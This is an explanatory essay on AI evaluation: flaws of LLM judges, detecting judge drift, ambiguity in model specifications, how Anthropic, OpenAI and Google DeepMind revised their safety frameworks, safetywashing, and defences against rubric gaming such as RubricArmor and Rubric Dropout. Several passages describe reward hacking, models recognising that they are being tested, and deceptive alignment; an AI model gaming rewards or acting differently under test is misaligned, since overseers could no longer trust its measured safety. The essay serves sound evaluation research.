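A judge that applies a criterion should reverse its verdict when the criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama. They used another model to reverse the meaning of one criterion per conversation, without changing the answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

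These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In most cases the judge ruled that the answer failed both versions (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama), which is sometimes correct. Suppose the original criterion requires the answer to say that a drug raises potassium levels, and the reversed one requires it to say that the drug lowers them. An answer that never mentions potassium fails both. The researchers checked by hand that the rewritten criteria reversed the original meaning, but this pair would pass that check.

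They also ran the opposite test, which avoids this difficulty. They kept the criterion fixed and generated two answers, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of cases and both wrong in 17.8%. In the remaining 44%, it gave both answers the same verdict. Random guessing on each answer would get both right 25% of the time. Some of the generated answers may have missed their target, and the judge was a small model, so we can infer little from the result about the strongest judges now available, but it matters for anyone who uses a small model to save money on grading.

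*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges from different companies. It measured how steady each judge's verdicts were after an irrelevant change, such as a change of format, and how often the verdicts responded to a change that mattered. The judges scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responsiveness. They tended to notice when a claim became broader, but mostly missed it when a claim became more definite. In medical advice, a judge with that weakness might treat "this could be an infection" and "this is an infection" as the same.

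A judge could agree with people fairly often without taking the content of the answers into account. When Chen and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the surface form of the answers in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons, it matched 67.4% of the human votes.

Some judges may instead follow the written criterion too literally. Human graders often share conventions that the rubric leaves out. For example, teachers may compare an English learner's essay with those of other learners, while a judge that has only the rubric's description of a top grade may expect much more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges departed from human graders in the same direction where a grade's meaning seemed to depend on such conventions. The data can't separate this explanation from others, such as similar training or a reluctance to award top grades.

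### Has the system changed, or the judge?

Companies often use a model judge to monitor a product continuously. If the average score falls, the product may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter because its provider updated it without notice. To tell the two apart, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having people grade a fixed set of answers, called anchors, before monitoring begins. The judge then regrades one anchor at regular intervals. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge.

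Individual gaps vary, and a team that checks for a change after every new grade will eventually see one by chance. Li avoids this with a running bet. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets repeatedly that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, g is the latest gap between judge and human, and q is the average gap before monitoring began. Gaps run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the judge and the human gave the same grade. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, and the gambler has no expected profit. The chance of ever multiplying the money by 100 is then at most 1%.

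Suppose the judge used to match the human grades and now gives scores 0.2 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Then q is 0.5 and g averages 0.4. With λ set to 1, the first gambler's money grows by about 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors, which takes about 245 items if an anchor follows every fifth item. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient. Two gamblers on each of five rating scales make ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

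A separate monitor tracks declines in the product's scores. If only that monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the decline to the product. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of items afterwards, the method attributes the decline to the judge, because a changed judge makes the evidence about the product unreliable. It therefore attributes the decline to the judge even when both have changed.

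Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries of online posts, using 200 anchors. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge without notice, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy case because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor only detects falling scores. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test. With the longest waiting period, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. By comparison, a standard statistical test repeated after every anchor raised false alarms in 75% of chatbot runs where nothing had changed.

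The result depends on having enough anchors. In a simulation with 50 anchors, used after every twentieth item, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 98 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. The human grades also have to remain a sensible standard, because if people come to want something different from the product, the anchors still measure agreement with what they wanted before.

Fixed anchors can also miss what *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. The judge stays the same, but its verdicts no longer match what people intend because users start asking about new subjects or the company changes its policy. The old anchors contain none of the new cases, so the judge still grades the anchors as before. Someone has to grade new cases by hand to find the drift.

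### Ambiguity in the principles given to models

AI companies also write principles for training models, in documents called model specifications or constitutions. A judge model may use these principles to choose which answers to reward during training, so an ambiguous principle can affect the trained model's behaviour as well as its score.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for ambiguity by creating more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. A model can do what the user asks or protect the company from a promise that may be false.

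Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of these ratings to measure disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

The researchers then checked whether disagreement pointed to faults in OpenAI's specification, which they chose because it was the only detailed one available to the public. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole specification and decided by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. This table compares two samples of 1,000 requests:

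| Do the five OpenAI models comply? | Random requests | Requests on which these models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some comply | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The bottom row shows that when five models gave very different answers, it was more common for all five to fail, even though at least one answer ought to be acceptable. This suggests that some principles conflict so badly that they are hard to satisfy together. The top row shows that the judges accepted all five answers in 17.9% of the requests that divided the models, so the specification gave little guidance on which was better.

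The judges also disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.42. Of the requests with the most disagreement between models, all five models failed on 9.7% when failure was decided by majority vote, but on 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different interpretations of the principles.

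The researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations. Several of them worked at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. But the judges' disagreement is hard to attribute to that, since all three had the same text.

He and colleagues tested two remedies borrowed from law. One rewrites an ambiguous rule until readers apply it more consistently, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. The other leaves the rule unchanged but tells the model how to interpret it, using principles like those courts follow. They applied both to 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a panel of models judge whether the rules permitted each response.

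The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, which is zero when the whole panel agrees and highest when it splits evenly. For a panel of five, a 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 4–1 split 0.72. Both remedies significantly reduced disagreement. The researchers don't think every vague rule is a mistake, since broad wording can adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw. But they are concerned that the training methods they examined have nothing like the precedents, appeals and records of lawmakers' intent that limit how far courts can stray in their interpretations.

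Lower entropy shows that the panel agrees, but it may agree on the wrong reading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from Thai bar exam essays. The rubric allowed two legitimate readings of how to treat a correct conclusion with incomplete legal reasoning, and the human examiners split between them. Only one of the 26 model judges graded as the minority of examiners did, marking down any essay that lacked the decisive citation even if its conclusion was right. A majority vote among the models would have looked decisive despite the rubric's ambiguity.

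### Telling refinement from harmful drift

Since people can't foresee every case, evaluators sometimes have to change their criteria. Three questions help to distinguish an improvement from a convenient excuse:

- Did they decide on the change before they knew how it would affect the result?
- Did they regrade earlier cases under the new criterion?
- Does their reason refer to the intended property?

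Evaluators can meet the first condition and still learn from real outputs by developing the criteria on one batch of answers, finalizing the wording, and then grading a fresh batch without knowing which system wrote which answer. If they revise the criteria after seeing the final scores, they know which systems the changes will help.

If graders don't regrade earlier replies after a criterion changes, the total can mix two standards. Suppose a hospital passes 90% of a chatbot's first 150 replies, tightens a criterion, and passes 70% of the next 150. The combined pass rate of 80% doesn't describe the chatbot's performance under either version of the criterion. If regrading every earlier reply is impractical, the hospital can regrade a random sample. If it regrades 50 and no verdict changes, probably fewer than 6% of all the earlier verdicts would change.

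The nurse began to fail noncommittal replies because they were useless to patients, which is a reason about the quality of the advice, whereas a committee that drops an item because too few chatbots pass it is giving a reason about the pass rate. A stated reason is weak evidence by itself because it is easy to invent afterwards. The evidence is stronger if the nurse predicts which earlier verdicts will change before regrading the replies.

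By these standards, the relaxed proper-noun rule looks doubtful. The two participants relaxed it after seeing outputs that broke it, apparently because of how the outputs varied rather than what a reader would need from the list. The dietitian who ruled out certain diets was also reacting to an answer, but did so out of concern about harm to patients, and anyone could apply the new criterion to the other answers.

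The questions are a rule of thumb, and a change can fail one and still be right. OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified after its own model had failed many of the problems, so it knew which way corrections would move the score. Its engineers still found tests that rejected working code. But an evaluator who reviews only failures will find only mistakes that lowered the score. On SWE-bench Pro, the most common complaint was that the tests accepted incomplete fixes, and evaluators can find such faults only by rechecking some of the solutions that passed.

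## How have AI companies changed their own safety criteria?

AI companies also revise the rules meant to stop them from releasing a dangerous model. They often do so while already training or testing the next model the rules will apply to.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

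An AI company's safety policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that a model needs once it crosses them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Developers check for this ability with proxy tests, such as questions about laboratory work. The safeguards include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers.

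Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but on tests for dangerous capabilities a low score is more convenient because it spares them cost and delay. They also set the thresholds themselves and can change them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies and finds that twelve companies explain how they will update their policy and eight give conditions for halting development.

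### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes back to the first version. The first major revision came in October 2024, a week before the company released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before that revision, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have required stricter safeguards. Afterwards, this would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that these abilities didn't justify the stricter safeguards.

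The same revision replaced tests specified in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, and dropped a required safety margin that allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest tests had been three days late and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company plausibly explained that frequent deadlines had left too little time for thorough testing and that nobody knew how to calculate the right margin, but it had also just failed to meet the two requirements it relaxed.

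In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of a model. The old version did not cover theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version did not cover theft by any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the public chatbot than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

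The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The earlier version was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

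Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its competitors at that level of capability can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs.

Anthropic reworded its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. A model now crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons require. The company wanted to track the threat more closely, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help.

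### When does AI count as accelerating AI research?

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI dramatically speeds up its own development:

| Date | Threshold or change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
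| April 2026 | The doubling refers to the growth of AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | It doesn't count if AI merely prevents progress from slowing down |

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy, but the two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's current example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is equivalent to an 81-fold increase in scale.

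Doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold as Anthropic clarified it, because progress also depends on computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more would be needed. If the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour matter about equally in finding those improvements, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.

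The July change covers a different case. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. The tools have then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress isn't accelerating. Anthropic doesn't count this doubling because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement.

A model can also cross the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is much harder than replacing an entry-level researcher, which was the lower level set in March 2025. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rewrite two weeks later removed the lower level.

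Anthropic's change to its research thresholds is a strong example for critics who say that companies move the bar as a model approaches it. However, the lower level mainly required Anthropic to analyse the risk that a model would pursue its own goals, and the company now does a similar analysis for models with extensive access to sensitive systems and some capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic also acknowledges that it may be sensible to add a research threshold that is earlier or easier to measure.

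### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Under the trial version, a model would have reached the highest risk level if its persuasive power was "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests.

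OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to deal with the risk by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the risk.

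A similar risk, harmful manipulation, returned a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company published the framework in May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice.

The 2025 revision also changed the conditions for release. Fortune reports that OpenAI previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing a "high-risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical-risk" one if a competitor had already released a similar model. The change for high-risk models is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could already qualify if its safeguards were good enough. The clause about competitors more clearly loosens the conditions, because another company's release doesn't make OpenAI's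 model less capable of harm.

One early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it called the framework a weak commitment because OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025, the day before releasing an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, the company dropped autonomy as a separate area and added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control.

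In September 2025, about two months before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies had much the same technology but disagreed about whether a safety framework should cover this risk.

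Sharper definitions can leave a gap below the threshold, where a model is worrying but doesn't yet trigger any response. Google DeepMind partly filled this gap in April 2026 by adding "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats, which Anthropic had largely excluded from ASL-3 a year earlier.

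### When a model passes every test

A threshold test is most useful while models fail it. If a model can't complete research tasks that take an expert a few hours, it can't replace a research team. Once it completes them all, the developer knows only that the model is good at short tasks, and needs another way to judge whether it could replace the team.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against its research threshold, it conceded that its conclusion depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR also noted that people answer such questions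 inaccurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The same mistake would lead staff to overrate a model, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff overlooked a dangerous ability.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key area. Both kinds of evidence came after the model's release, so they could support the decision only in hindsight.

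By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company turned to indicators of how fast its models were improving. It put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", just under the threshold, in the public version of its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called exceeding that factor plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated from one of the private indicators that the factor was 1.97.

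METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the company last reworded it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In a separate assessment of progress up to October, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With the threshold at exactly 2, that range is compatible with either verdict. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

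Using broader evidence let Anthropic and METR keep assessing models after the tests had stopped being informative, but outsiders can no longer repeat the assessment. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a published test, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's word. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their own work, which is a fair concern if acceleration is the danger.

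Expert judgement doesn't always favour the company. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. This was more cautious than waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold.

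### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's next decision about the research threshold appeared in the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. In late October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

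A day earlier, in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the current policy covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. Including forecasts makes sense because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time a new model's benchmark scores show it, so safeguards that depend on those scores will be late.

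A forecast is even harder to check than a survey. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts for future models but could not share them because of redactions.

### Safety scores that track capability

Companies also publish safety benchmarks, on which a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model. Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), investigated whether these benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They combined the results of ordinary capability tests into one score for each of dozens of models, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models followed the capability ranking. For *n* models, the rank correlation is

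ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models finish in the same order on both except that the last two swap places, the correlation is 0.9. If the rankings are unrelated, it is around 0.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute. A developer could therefore build a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing. They want safety research to focus on goals that are measurably separate from general capability. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the bias benchmark BBQ in 2026, so the problem seems to persist.

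A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more may tell users fewer falsehoods, which benefits them whatever the cause. But the developer would probably have got that improvement without any safety work. If models of a certain capability usually score 80 on a safety benchmark and a new one scores 81, the developer's safety training accounts for about one point, even if the previous, weaker model scored only 65.

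### Correction or a moving bar?

The companies describe most of these revisions as corrections. Their first thresholds were guesses about technology that didn't exist yet, and some were poor. Several changes made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added earlier warning levels. Anthropic added outside review of some risk reports and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request more.

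Critics point to the timing. Of about a dozen revisions by the three companies between October 2024 and July 2026, at least four came in the eight days before a model release. If a company releases a model every two months, about one day in eight falls in such a window, so one or two would be expected by chance. The sample is small, though, and the timing may be innocent. A company that plans to update its policy has good reason to do so before a release, so that the new rules apply to the new model.

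The documents show what changed, when, and the company's stated reason. They seldom show whether the next model would have crossed the old threshold, which matters more than the timing. Of the three questions for telling refinement from harmful drift, the one about regrading earlier cases would help most here. Anthropic could have assessed Opus 4.6 under both the entry-level criterion and its replacement and published both results. Outside evaluators with access to unredacted evidence could make the same comparison.

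The evidence tentatively suggests that Anthropic did not reword its threshold in July 2026 to avoid meeting it. The new wording excluded the case in which AI only keeps progress steady, but METR found that progress had sped up, so the exclusion probably made little difference. Four months after the rewording, Anthropic announced that it had met the new threshold.

By then, meeting the threshold had fewer consequences. If Anthropic redacts important information from the public version of a risk report on such a model, it has to obtain an outside review of the report. It also plans to log and monitor all critical AI development. It doesn't have to pause unless one of its two conditions about competitors applies. A company can weaken its policy without moving a threshold by changing what happens when a model crosses it.

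*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

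## Which changes to the measure reduce gaming?

An evaluator can change the test or rubric itself, rather than move a threshold, so that tricks no longer raise the score. Some changes make a measure harder to memorise, and others make it harder to satisfy with little effort or to recognise as a test.

### Hidden and rotating tests

If an evaluator keeps its questions private, a model can't memorise the answers from the public web. Private questions can still leak whenever a developer runs the test on its own servers, because the developer receives every prompt. Replacing the questions at intervals, known as rotation, limits the damage from a leak.

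Rotating the test questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model scores 70% on the spring questions and its successor scores 66% on the autumn ones, the successor may be worse or the questions may be harder. The evaluator can find out by running the older model on the autumn questions too. If it also scores 66%, the two models are probably about equally good.

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Luck still inflates that score unless the evaluator retests the winning version on new questions.

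Keeping a test private helps protect it against memorisation, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and classify each one as real use or a test. It classified 98.9% of transcripts from a private OpenAI question-answering test as tests, and 99.5% of those from a private coding test. The rates for public benchmarks were almost the same. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

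### Several measures instead of one

In 2020 Thomas and Uminsky proposed using several metrics, partly because a single metric is easier to game. This helps less if the metrics share the same flaws.

Return to the example in which quality and error both have a variance of 1, so that a system scoring 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5. Now suppose the evaluator averages *k* such tests, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of *r*. The error in the average has a variance of

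r + (1 − r) / k

and the expected quality of a system with an average score of 3 is 3 divided by 1 plus that variance:

| Number of tests | Independent errors (r = 0) | Half shared (r = 0.5) | Same error in every test (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 2.82 | 1.96 | 1.50 |

As the evaluator adds tests, the expected quality approaches 3 if errors are independent but can never exceed 2 if they are half-shared.

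Flaws shared by several tests matter even more when someone is trying to raise the score. Suppose a real improvement would add 8 points to each of four tests, and a trick that works on only one of them would add 20 points to that test. A developer judged on that test alone gains more from the trick. A developer judged on the average of all four gains more from the real improvement, which adds 8 points to the average while the trick adds 5. But if the trick is to write longer answers, and all four graders give longer answers higher scores, it could add 20 points to each test and therefore 20 to the average.

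Reward models learn to predict people's ratings and supply the reward in training. Combining several of them mitigates reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024), as cited in Yang and colleagues' paper on Rubric Dropout. An evaluator who wants independent errors should probably combine different kinds of evidence, such as rubric scores and patient outcomes, before adding another model judge.

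### Penalising errors

Rubrics mostly reward answers for including things, and models trained on them learn to include too much. One remedy is to subtract points for false statements. Suppose each correct, relevant statement earns one point and each false one costs *c* points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, adding a statement changes its expected score by

p − c(1 − p)

If a correct claim earns 1 point and a false one loses c points, including a claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct, p, is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, any guess that might be right is worth including. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should be more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 4 points, more than 80% sure. The total penalty grows with each false claim, whereas a single criterion such as "contains no false claim" penalizes only the first.

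The evaluator still has to choose *c*, and a high value rewards answers that say very little. The verifier also has to notice false statements, which is harder than finding a required fact because the rubric doesn't list the possible errors. The RIFL method avoids some of this difficulty by adding a fixed set of criteria that penalise known failures. Yang and colleagues object that someone has to write these criteria, and a fixed list leaves out failures that nobody has seen yet.

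### Checking the rubric with an overall judgement

An evaluator can also ask a second judge, who doesn't see the rubric, which answers are better overall. If the rubric score rises while this judge thinks the answers are getting worse, the rubric is probably missing something. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study exposed an incomplete medical rubric this way.

An overall judgement has its own weaknesses, such as favouring fluent answers, so a disagreement between the two measures is only a reason to look at the answers. The overall judgement is also more useful as a check than as a reward, because a model trained on it could learn to exploit it too, and the evaluator would then need a third measure.

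### RubricArmor

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build an overall judgement into the writing of the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, came out in October and looks for weaknesses before training begins. A different team developed Rubric Dropout.

In each round, an AI agent called the attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion in the rubric despite a serious defect. For example, if a rubric asks only for the capital of France, the attacker might answer that it is Paris, a city in Asia. If the verifier gives the answer full marks, a quality judge decides whether the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. If so, another agent revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if it lowers the defective answer's score and a reviewer agrees that it leaves the valid criteria intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds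 in a row bring no accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. A rubric earned full credit for a pair if the better answer scored higher, and half credit if the two tied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| How the rubric was made | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
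| Attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes an answer without deliberate defects, and nobody checks it | 72.8% |
| Best rival method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little unless it also had to produce a bad answer that passed. The rubrics grew only slightly, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one group of tests, so the improvement didn't come from added length. The gain varied with the model that wrote the rubrics. On the same tests, accuracy rose from 62% to 74% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, whose first drafts were already much better.

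The team also trained three small models on RubricArmor's rubrics, using 2,000 questions from WildChat, and compared them with models trained on rubrics from four other methods. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. On a chatbot test that adjusts for answer length, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a win rate of 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on directly written rubrics and 24.3% with RubricArmor. Qwen3-4B gained much less, with win rates of 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. The researchers call the length-adjusted results indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

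RubricArmor's main weakness is that the same model plays the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer. If that model is wrong about a medical fact, it may approve a rubric that rewards the error. The researchers acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric. Fewer attacks succeed in later rounds, but this may only mean that the attacker has stopped finding new kinds of attack. A model in training tries far more answers than seven rounds of attacks can cover.

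### Rubric Dropout

Rubric Dropout, from August 2026, makes the reward less predictable without changing the rubric's wording. Many criteria, such as "well organised", appear in rubrics for thousands of questions. A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can get credit for organisation at every step of training, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

At each step, Yang and colleagues remove a random fraction *f* of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three:

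R = Σ mₖwₖgₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here mₖ is 1 if criterion k is kept and 0 if it is dropped. As before, wₖ is the criterion's weight and gₖ is the verifier's verdict on it. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. The verifier makes no extra calls, since it still grades every criterion for the records.

On average, dropout favours the same answers as the full rubric, but it makes some answers' advantage less reliable. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 6 points. The first leads because of one criterion worth 6 points, and the second because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average 3 points, but the first is either 6 or 0, while the second is between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. Tricks that satisfy a single criterion should therefore spread more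 slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to separate questions with their own rubrics. It costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is why developers don't use such a judge for every answer. These are its average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

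| Model size (parameters) | Subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout runs, the medical run with the 4-billion-parameter model at 50% dropout. The repeat scored 23.1, about 3 points below the first run and no better than training without dropout. The largest model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are less likely to be due to chance, though each comes from a single run.

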